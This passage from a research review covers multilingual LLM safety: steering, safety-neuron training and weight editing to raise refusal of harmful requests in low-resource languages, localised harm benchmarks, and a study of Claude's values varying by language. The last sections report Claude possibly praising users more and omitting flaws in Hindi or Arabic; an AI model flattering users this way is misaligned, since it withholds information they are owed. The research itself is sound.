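Qwen and Gemma improved without examples in the target language, which is good evidence that the signal they use in English and German also works in Khmer or Sinhala. Llama's selectivity fell from 26.6 to 19.0 without such examples and rose to 41.5 with them. A threshold that suits high-resource languages is probably too high for Llama's low-resource scores, so the classifier labels many harmful requests harmless. The method then treats refusals of those requests as mistakes and tries to prevent them, which can leave Llama refusing less than before.

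Other comparisons suggest that the target-language examples mainly correct the threshold. Aziz and colleagues compared the pooled high-resource direction with a direction calculated from the target-language examples alone. With only a few examples, the high-resource direction usually classified requests better, and one or two per class were often enough to improve its threshold. A random direction did worse than the ten-axis classifier whenever both used the same target-language examples, so the threshold alone can't explain the gain.

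Examples from one low-resource language also helped in others. On a scale where 1 is perfect classification, Gemma's classifier scored 0.912 when the added examples and test requests were in the same language, and 0.908 when they were in different ones. Llama's classifier scored 0.804 and 0.628. A developer with no Yoruba examples might therefore use Khmer ones for Gemma, but not safely for Llama.

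The weak point in this evidence is the harmless requests, which come from Alpaca. Balani and Panda showed that such requests are easy to tell from harmful ones by form alone. The 32 harmless examples come from the same source as the test requests, so the classifier may partly be learning to recognize Alpaca requests in Amharic. The refusal rate could be much higher for harmless requests that sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill the lights.

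The repair also raised refusal of the harmful requests in IndoSafety, many of which concern local harms, from 6.0% to 68.1% in Qwen, from 14.9% to 88.7% in Gemma and from 16.2% to 60.4% in Llama. Adding the direction to every request, without using the classifier, raised these figures by only another 2 to 4 percentage points, so the classifier recognised most of these unfamiliar harms. This comparison included no harmless requests, however.

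The repair barely changed general ability, with average Global MMLU scores moving by 0.0 to 0.6 points in the four low-resource languages the benchmark covers. This is less reassuring than it looks, because if a model was already close to guessing, as Gemma was in Amharic, its score had little room to fall. Generating an answer took 0.7 to 2.2% longer. The repair leaves the weights unchanged, but it requires access to hidden states, so only the developer could apply it to a closed commercial model.

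### Finding units that languages share

Li, Yong and Bach had traced toxic text in several languages to a few dozen neurons in mGPT. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues looked for a similar set of neurons behind refusals in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They compared English with nine other languages, including Swahili, Bengali, Nepali and Afrikaans, as well as Chinese and Italian.

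For each language, they gave the model 802 harmful requests with refusals and 1,000 ordinary requests with answers. They scored each neuron by how much its activation contributed to the reply, took the top 3% in each layer for refusals, and discarded any that were also in the top 3% for ordinary answers.

They then linked the remaining neurons in neighbouring layers into what they call safety pathways, using two kinds of evidence. The first is co-activation. Suppose that two neurons are each active on half of the harmful requests. If they were unrelated, both would be active on 25%. If both are in fact active on 40%, their correlation, called the phi coefficient, is

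(0.40 − 0.25) ÷ 0.25 = 0.6

A link had to be stronger for harmful requests than for ordinary ones, but the minimum phi coefficient was only 0.02, so a very weak association could qualify. The second kind of evidence is propagation, which means that changing one neuron's activation changes the activation of a neuron in the next layer more than random interventions do. The shared pathway consists of the links that appear in both the English pathway and another language's pathway.

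To test whether these pathways matter, Miao and colleagues suppressed the shared ones and measured the rate of unsafe answers in languages other than English. On AdvBench-x, the rate rose from 31% to 53% in Llama and from 33% to 92% in Qwen3. Suppressing the same number of random pathways changed it by less than half a percentage point. In Qwen3, however, suppressing the whole pathway raised the rate only to 83%, less than suppressing the shared part alone. The shared part evidently matters, but the effects of the links don't simply add up.

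### Training only those units

The repair trains the model on harmful requests and refusals in English and their translations, but updates only the weights in the English safety pathway, which are 0.46 to 0.71% of all weights. Llama's unsafe answers in Swahili fell from 48.6% to 1.4% on AdvBench-x and from 37.8% to 5.7% on MultiJail. With MPO, which Zhao and colleagues used to copy the strength of English preferences into other languages, the rates were 5.4% and 10.8% in the same comparison.

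Earlier experiments had shown that training on translated refusals alone can reduce unsafe answers, so the important question is whether the choice of weights to train matters. This table shows unsafe answers on MultiJail, averaged over up to 12 languages, after training different parts of each model on the same task.

| What the training updates | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
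| Nothing (original model) | 10.9% | 31.9% | 28.1% |
| Random pathways of equal size | 9.6% | 9.0% | 26.9% |
| An ordinary adapter | 2.5% | 5.9% | 24.9% |
| All weights | 8.7% | 8.9% | 24.5% |
| English safety pathway | 2.5% | 5.0% | 8.3% |

The location clearly matters in Qwen3, where only the safety pathway gave a large reduction. In Llama, random pathways achieved 85% of the improvement, and in Gemma an ordinary adapter did just as well. The method works in all three models, but strong support for the explanation behind it comes mainly from Qwen3.

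Miao and colleagues explain the transfer with a formula like the one for a single training step. If *g*ₑ and *g*ₒ are lists of how fast the English and other-language losses change with each shared weight, then the change in the other language's loss is approximately

−*η* (*g*ₑ · *g*ₒ + α *g*ₒ · *g*ₒ)

where α is the weight given to translated examples. The first term is transfer from English, which helps only if the two lists point in similar directions. The second is direct learning from the translations, and can't be negative before the minus sign, so it helps even if the languages share nothing. Good results with translated data therefore don't prove that English training transferred.

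Leaving out the target language's examples removes that second source of improvement. When Miao and colleagues trained Gemma without Nepali data, the share of its Nepali answers on MultiJail that were unsafe still fell from 13.7% to 2.9%. When they left out Bengali, the unsafe share in Bengali fell less, from 13.0% to 7.3%. Nepali may have benefited from the Bengali data, since the languages are related.

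Training on English data alone gave mixed results. It cut Gemma's rate of unsafe answers on MultiJail from 12.3% to 3.9%, but Qwen3 still answered 23.4% of requests unsafely, compared with 8.3% after training with translations. The paper's tables put Qwen3's starting rate at 15.2% for one set of languages and 28.1% for a slightly larger one, so it is unclear whether English-only training helped Qwen3. *One Anchor for All* (2026) also trains only shared safety neurons on English data, in models that read images as well as text, and reports that the benefit spreads to other languages.

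The side effects were small where the researchers measured them. Llama's score on multilingual mathematics problems went from 40.7% to 40.9%, and its knowledge score from 51.9% to 51.4%. On XSTest, an English test that includes harmless requests that look harmful, refusals fell slightly in Gemma and Llama but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen3, the model that benefited most from the choice of weights. The models also seldom refused multilingual exam questions, but these hardly resemble harmful requests, so neither test shows whether Qwen3 now refuses innocent Swahili questions about danger.

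### Making translations agree

Training a model on a request changes its answer to a translation of that request in proportion to how much the hidden states for the two versions overlap. In *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to increase this overlap by adding a consistency loss to ordinary safety training, such as supervised fine-tuning or DPO in English.

For each training request, they take its translations, record each one's final-token hidden state at a chosen layer, and pass it through a small linear map that they train along with the model. They scale the resulting vectors to length 1 and set them side by side as the columns of a table *Z*. The singular values of *Z*, written σ₁, σ₂ and so on from largest to smallest, measure how far the columns spread in different directions. If all translations lie along one line, only σ₁ is above zero. The loss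 for one request is

−log [exp(σ₁/τ) ÷ (exp(σ₁/τ) + exp(σ₂/τ) + …)]

where τ controls how sharply it favours the largest value. With two languages whose vectors have cosine similarity *c* of at least zero, the singular values are √(1 + *c*) and √(1 − *c*). If τ is 1, the losses are:

| Cosine similarity | σ₁ | σ₂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 1.26 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| 0.98 | 1.41 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
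| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 0.22 |

Training lowers the loss by making the translations more alike, while the English examples teach the model what to answer. The method therefore needs translated requests, but it doesn't need answers in Swahili or Pashto, or Swahili speakers to rank answers. It also handles all the languages in a single step instead of matching each one to English separately.

Bu and colleagues applied the method to English, Chinese, Russian, Japanese, Arabic, Bengali, Swahili, Urdu, Pashto and Kurdish. They report that it brought safety in the other languages close to the English level, with limited effect on general ability, and that the benefit extended to languages outside the training set. They also measured agreement, the share of language pairs in which the responses to a given request are both safe or both unsafe. If a model answers safely in eight of ten languages, 29 of the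 45 pairs agree, or 64%. A model that answers unsafely in all ten scores 100%, so agreement means little without the safety rate. Their main measures do not include refusals of harmless requests.

That omission matters because the loss measures overall similarity and has no separate term for harm. For the first section's hidden states (10, 3) and (10, 1), which differ only in harm, the loss is 0.25, already close to the minimum of 0.22, so training does little to close the gap in harm unless the trained map magnifies it. The loss also doesn't keep different requests apart, since a map that sent every request to the same vector would minimize it. Evidence that the model learned something more useful therefore has to come from the safety results.

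Harm and language may also be hard to separate. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) qualifies the assumption that models represent safety separately from language identity. If the two are entangled, pushing translations together could also blur the information a model uses to choose its reply language. Llama 3.1 already showed this problem after English DPO training. *Z* contains nothing about the language of the reply, so the consistency loss doesn't prevent this.

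The approach is not unique. Aziz and colleagues group it with *LASA* (2026), another method that trains representations to agree across languages.

### Calculating new weights directly

Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) avoid step-by-step training in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*. They first identify safety neurons, whose activations differ strongly between harmful and harmless requests. Amplifying the English safety neurons reduced unsafe answers in several languages, but unevenly. The English set overlapped less with the sets for low-resource languages, so amplifying it may strengthen the wrong pattern in those languages.

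Their repair changes the weights that feed these neurons, so that a harmful request in another language activates them as its English version does. Let *X* hold the inputs to a layer for harmful requests in the other language, *S* the inputs for harmless requests, and *D* the difference between the English activations and the ones that *X* currently produces. The edit Δ*W* minimises

‖*X* Δ*W* − *D*‖² + γ‖*S* Δ*W*‖² + λ‖Δ*W*‖²

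The first term asks the edit to close the gap for harmful requests, the second to leave harmless ones alone, and the third to stay small. Here λ only sets the strength of the last penalty. The solution follows from a formula:

Δ*W* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + γ*S*ᵀ*S* + λ*I*)⁻¹ *X*ᵀ*D*

where *I* is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The researchers then simplify the edit so that it acts along only a few directions. In Llama 3.2 1B, 4 directions worked about as well as 512, which suggests that the change needed for refusal is fairly simple.

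An invented example shows what the edit needs to work. Each input has one number for topic and one for harm, the desired increase for the harmful request is 4, and γ and λ are both 1.

| Language | Harmful input | Harmless input | Increase, harmful | Increase, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear harm signal | (2, 2) | (2, 0) | 3.3 | 0.6 |
| Faint harm signal | (2, 0.25) | (2, 0) | 1.9 | 1.7 |

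The edit can only redirect information about harm that the model already has. It closes most of the gap in refusals and barely affects harmless requests when that signal is clear, but if the signal is faint, it can hardly increase refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones.

Liang and colleagues tested models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights on 313 harmful requests in each of eight languages: English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Japanese, Thai, Indonesian, Bengali and Hebrew. They used a safety classifier to count the unsafe answers.

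| Model | All eight languages | Bengali | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.3% → 17.5% | 57.2% → 46.0% | 34.8% → 36.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.7% → 6.5% | 35.1% → 20.8% | 12.5% → 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 25.7% → 8.9% | 50.2% → 35.8% | 31.9% → 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.3% → 5.0% | 31.3% → 19.2% | 15.3% → 7.7% |

Unsafe answers fell overall after the edit, but by a smaller percentage in Bengali than in the other languages combined. Bengali had the highest rate of unsafe answers before the edit in all four models. In Qwen2.5 7B, for example, the rate fell by 39% in Bengali and by 65% across the other languages. Hebrew answers became slightly less safe in both Llama models. The edit was meant for languages whose safety neurons overlap little with the English ones, but it seems to work best where the model was already fairly safe. MPO did better in Qwen2.5 7B, with 3.4% unsafe answers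 overall, and combining the two methods lowered the rate to 1.2%.

Mathematics and knowledge scores mostly changed by less than three points, but they depended heavily on the anchor data used to protect ordinary ability. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing one of the two kinds of anchor data lowered the mathematics score from 18.4% to 11.0%, and removing the other lowered it to 0.1%. Liang and colleagues did not measure how often the models refused harmless requests, although the second term of their formula is meant to limit that kind of side effect.

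A related repair copies whole layers. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, Shin and Hwang (2026) copied layers that carry safety features from a safety-trained model of a high-resource language into a model specialised in a low-resource language. The low-resource model became safer on MultiJail without further training and kept its general ability.

### Languages and models beyond the tests

These results are strong evidence that models have a usable shared signal in many of the tested languages. The clearest evidence is that Gemma and Qwen improved in six low-resource languages with a classifier built only from high-resource ones, and that Gemma refused more in Nepali without Nepali training data. Repairs that train on translations in the target language are weaker evidence, because the model may have learned something new from the translations.

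The signal is already weak in some of these languages. After calibration with 64 Amharic examples, Qwen refused 32.2% of harmful Amharic requests and 10.4% of harmless ones, and Llama did about as poorly. Gemma refused 91.6% of the harmful requests and 16.4% of the harmless ones. Whether the repair works in a language can therefore depend on the model, much as safety training in Amharic worked for Apertus but not for Olmo.

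None of the steering, pathway or weight-editing experiments included Bashkir, Twi or a model with more than 9 billion weights. Pashto and Kurdish, which Bu and colleagues included, are probably the closest to Bashkir and Twi in coverage. Larger models might represent rare languages more like English, which would make these repairs easier, or they might already refuse often enough to need little repair.

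Two simpler experiments extend this evidence a little. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* included Igala and models of up to 70 billion parameters, and Ivanova tested Bashkir in a 14-billion-parameter model. In both experiments, an English signal increased refusals, though not in every model or for every request. At least part of the refusal mechanism therefore works in these languages.

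A repair for Bashkir would also need a classifier that can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A classifier built from high-resource languages might well fail at the layer Ivanova used, where the Bashkir and English directions hardly overlapped, but do better at a later layer. A few hundred Bashkir requests would be enough for a first test, with the harmless ones worded like the harmful ones.

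## Local harms and values that English training leaves out

Most tests of refusal in other languages use harmful requests translated from English. They measure whether a model that refuses a request in English also refuses it in Hausa, but they don't cover harms that English data never described. A model could therefore pass a translated test in every language and still help with something that only Hausa speakers would recognise as harmful.

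Neuwinger and colleagues, who built the MSafeTemp dataset, give slurs specific to one community as an example of a local harm. Suppose someone asks a model for a joke using such a word. English safety training teaches the model not to insult ethnic groups, and that lesson may well transfer. But the model can apply it only if it has learned that the word is an insult, and English text may not have taught it that. Neuwinger and colleagues argue that safety in such cases depends on how much the model has learned about a culture, not on transfer.

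### Literal and localised requests in four African languages

Oppong and colleagues tested whether local wording changes the refusal signal. They prepared two versions of each harmful request in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For the literal version, native speakers corrected a machine translation but stayed close to the English. For the localised version, they rewrote the request as people in their community might naturally put it. The native speakers, who were co-authors of the paper, followed shared guidelines, checked each other's work and discussed disagreements until they agreed.

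The published examples mostly change the wording but not the harm. In a Swahili request for help opening a fake bank account, the literal version uses "bandia" for fake, while the localised one uses "feki", a borrowing from English. Natural wording can therefore be closer to English than a careful translation is. Rewriting can also change the meaning, as when an English question about whether a business can sue a competitor for defamation became a statement in localised Hausa that the speakers will sue an enemy.

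Oppong and colleagues report cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996 between the two forms and call the forms semantically aligned. These figures compare each form's harmful-harmless difference, not the requests themselves, and both differences use the same harmless texts. Anything that distinguishes the harmful requests from those texts, such as topic or length, appears in both differences and raises their similarity.

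Suppose that this common part has length 5, and that each form adds a part of its own with length 1, at right angles to the common part and to the other form's addition. The cosine similarity is then

5² ÷ (5² + 1²) = 0.96

even though the two additions have nothing in common. The high similarities are therefore compatible with local wording that matters a great deal to the model.

The retained component is the harmful-harmless gap along the English refusal direction, as a percentage of the English gap. Comparing retained components can show whether localising matters for refusal. The table shows how many percentage points localising added or removed at layer 16.

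| Language | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | −1.3 | −0.9 | −2.0 |
| Hausa | −2.3 | −2.1 | −3.2 |
| Amharic | −0.2 | −0.1 | +1.7 |
| Swahili | −0.3 | +0.4 | −1.2 |

Localising the requests weakened the English signal in ten cases and strengthened it in two (Amharic in Qwen and Swahili in Llama). The effect can also reverse between layers of the same model. In Llama's later layers, the literal Swahili requests have a stronger signal than the localised ones.

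These changes are all small, averaging about one point. Literal translation had already removed most of the English signal, so localising could weaken it only a little further. The same experiment would be more informative in a language where the model usually refuses translated requests.

A weaker signal also didn't reliably mean fewer refusals. Oppong and colleagues added up the probabilities each model gave to a list of standard refusal phrases. In Hausa, where localising weakened the signal in all three models, the average probability of a refusal phrase rose from 3.57% to 3.95%. Across all languages and models, it rose from 1.05% to 1.15%. This measure is crude because it misses refusals that use other words or an unexpected language, but the results don't support the idea that localising always makes refusal less likely.

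Oppong and colleagues also adapted a small set of English requests from African communities to Ghanaian life and translated them into Twi. Native speakers who read the answers found that the models tended to treat culturally familiar requests more leniently or less consistently than the standard ones. The researchers acknowledge that the set is too small for strong conclusions.

### Local names in sixty languages

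MSafeTemp makes a similar comparison on a much larger scale. Its main test covers 60 languages and uses templates based on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, an English benchmark. Neuwinger and colleagues filled the blanks in each translated template with either generic harmful terms or local groups, events and institutions. A language model compiled the local material for each language, and a second model checked it. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers.

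| Model | Original English | Translated | Localised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 12.2 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 6.0 |

Local names lowered the average rate of unsafe answers in every model except Apertus 8B. Perhaps the name of a real extremist group is a clearer warning than a generic phrase. The localised set is also smaller, because many templates had no blank that a local name would fit, so the two averages cover different mixtures of requests. Testing only in English is not enough, since Olmo gave no unsafe answers to the English originals but failed on almost 14% of the translations.

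Localised tests can find failures that generic tests miss. Neuwinger and colleagues compared requests that differed only in whether they used generic or local names. The two versions led to unsafe answers about equally often, but frequently for different requests. The Jaccard index, which is the number of requests that fail in both versions divided by the number that fail in at least one, was between 0.40 and 0.45. About 45% of the failures found in only one version occurred only with local names.

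Of every 100 requests that fail in at least one version, roughly 42 fail in both, 32 fail only with generic terms, and 26 fail only with local names. A test limited to translations would miss about a quarter of these failures, and one limited to local names would miss about a third.

Some of this may have little to do with culture. Neuwinger and colleagues also found that testing each template with only one set of terms misses about half of those that can produce an unsafe answer, so a second set of generic terms would reveal new failures too. Isolating the effect of local names requires knowing how often two generic versions fail on the same requests, and the paper's main text doesn't give that figure. If their overlap were also about 0.4, the local names would have revealed new failures mainly by giving the model another chance to fail.

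Fluent speakers rated a sample of the dataset's requests 4.46 out of 5 for cultural fit, although most languages had no raters. Because every localised request is adapted from an English one, the method can replace one extremist group with another but can't add a kind of harm that is missing from the English list. This limit would remain even if every request fit its culture perfectly.

### Starting from the local harm

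Native speakers can avoid this limit by writing the requests themselves, as they did for part of IndoSafety (2025). Aziz and colleagues tested three open models, which rarely refused its harmful requests. But many of these harms are subtle as well as local, so we can't tell from the low refusal rates how much the local element matters. What the models learned from better-resourced languages also applies to at least some of the harms, since the repair by Aziz and colleagues made the models refuse most of the requests.

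Researchers could learn more by translating prompts in the opposite direction, from Indonesian into English. If a model refuses the English version but answers the Indonesian one, it probably has the necessary knowledge, but its safety training did not transfer to Indonesian. If it answers both, it may lack knowledge of the harm, or its developer may never have trained it to refuse such requests. Adding a sentence that explains the local term or event would help distinguish these two cases. A model that then refuses was missing the knowledge, while one that still answers probably needs different safety training.

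### Values that change with the language

Besides safety training, developers train models to be honest, tactful or cautious, and these traits may transfer between languages differently from refusal. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) examined them in 309,815 anonymised conversations, split evenly across three Claude models and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. All involved subjective tasks, such as advice about a job or a disagreement with a friend.

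Claude itself labelled each conversation for the presence or absence of 339 values, such as encouragement and accuracy. Anthropic then built four scales from values that tended to appear together. The researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values users expressed, so that a language wouldn't seem warmer just because its speakers asked for comfort more often. The table shows the languages at the ends of each scale.

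| Scale | Furthest towards the first value | Furthest towards the second |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Arabic | English |
| Warmth or rigour | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Depth or brevity | English | Arabic |
| Candour or execution | Dutch | Indonesian |

Claude's responses differed most between languages on two scales, warmth versus rigour and candour versus execution. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude showed warmth through polite language, humour and praise for the user's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Candour here means openness about uncertainty and mistakes, and execution means a more polished and confident answer.

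The four scales together capture only 15% of the variation between conversations. Anthropic ranks the languages in its written findings without saying how large the differences are, but its results for models give a rough idea of size. Claude Opus 4.7 was on average 0.24 standard deviations towards caution, and Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 towards deference. If the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, a random Opus conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models did not differ. Anthropic calls the differences between models small relative to the variation between conversations.

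The labels may also be biased by language. Sonnet 4.6, one of the models under study, assigned them, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. Anthropic checked the labelling on 800 conversations translated into eight languages but couldn't rule out some remaining bias. If Sonnet labelled ordinary Hindi politeness as warmth, that alone would produce part of the reported pattern.

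Greater deference doesn't necessarily mean weaker refusal. Opus 4.6, one of the three models in this study, did slightly better in Arabic than in English on Anthropic's earlier test of harmful requests. How much a model defers in a conversation about someone's career seems separate from how it handles a request for help with fraud.

### Failed transfer or suitable adaptation

Anthropic offers two explanations for the differences and doesn't choose between them. Training Claude to express consistent values may work better in languages with more data, in which case the differences are partly failures of transfer. Claude may also be following the conversational norms of each language. The ranking on warmth and rigour fits both explanations, because English and Russian have far more web text than Hindi and Arabic, and their speakers may also expect blunter feedback.

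The product manager hilaryan (2026), in *One Model, Many Personalities*, argues that imposing English-style rigour on every language would itself be a bias, and arguably a worse one. She also thinks some of the variation between languages is almost certainly an accident of which texts developers collected. A language's web text may be mostly news or official documents, which are poor evidence of how its speakers advise each other.

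There is also evidence that some values hardly change between languages. The Argument, an online magazine, reports that AI models strongly disagreed that men are better suited to leadership than women when asked in Hindi, Arabic, Chinese, English, French or Spanish. It found some exceptions, but the models mostly expressed liberal, secular views even in languages whose typical speakers don't share them. Opinions on such questions may transfer more fully than a manner of speaking does.

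Whether that is a success depends on whose values the developer chose. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, points out that particular people write the principles used to train a model, so the model may reflect their cultural perspective. Perfect transfer would then spread that perspective to every language. Many developers would accept this for a principle such as treating women and men equally, but it is harder to justify for a preference about how directly to criticise a stranger's work.

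An answer can also look better adapted to local culture than it is. Shrestha (2026), in *Beyond Surface Cues*, analysed 89,253 outputs from 12 models in English, French and Chinese. Translating the outputs made it much harder to identify the language a model had originally written in, and masking the names as well made it harder still. Some apparent cultural understanding may therefore be little more than the use of local names.

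Anthropic gives the example of a business plan that one user submits for feedback in Hindi and another in Russian. The Hindi speaker might come away with a higher opinion of the plan. That could be good adaptation if both answers identify the same flaws and the Hindi one just phrases them more gently. But if the Hindi answer leaves out a serious flaw, the Hindi speaker misses information that the Russian speaker received.

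Researchers could test this by giving Claude plans with known flaws, counting how many of the flaws it mentions in each language, and asking native speakers to judge the tone. The speakers would also need to say whether they understood how serious the flaws were, because a criticism can be so polite that the reader misses it.
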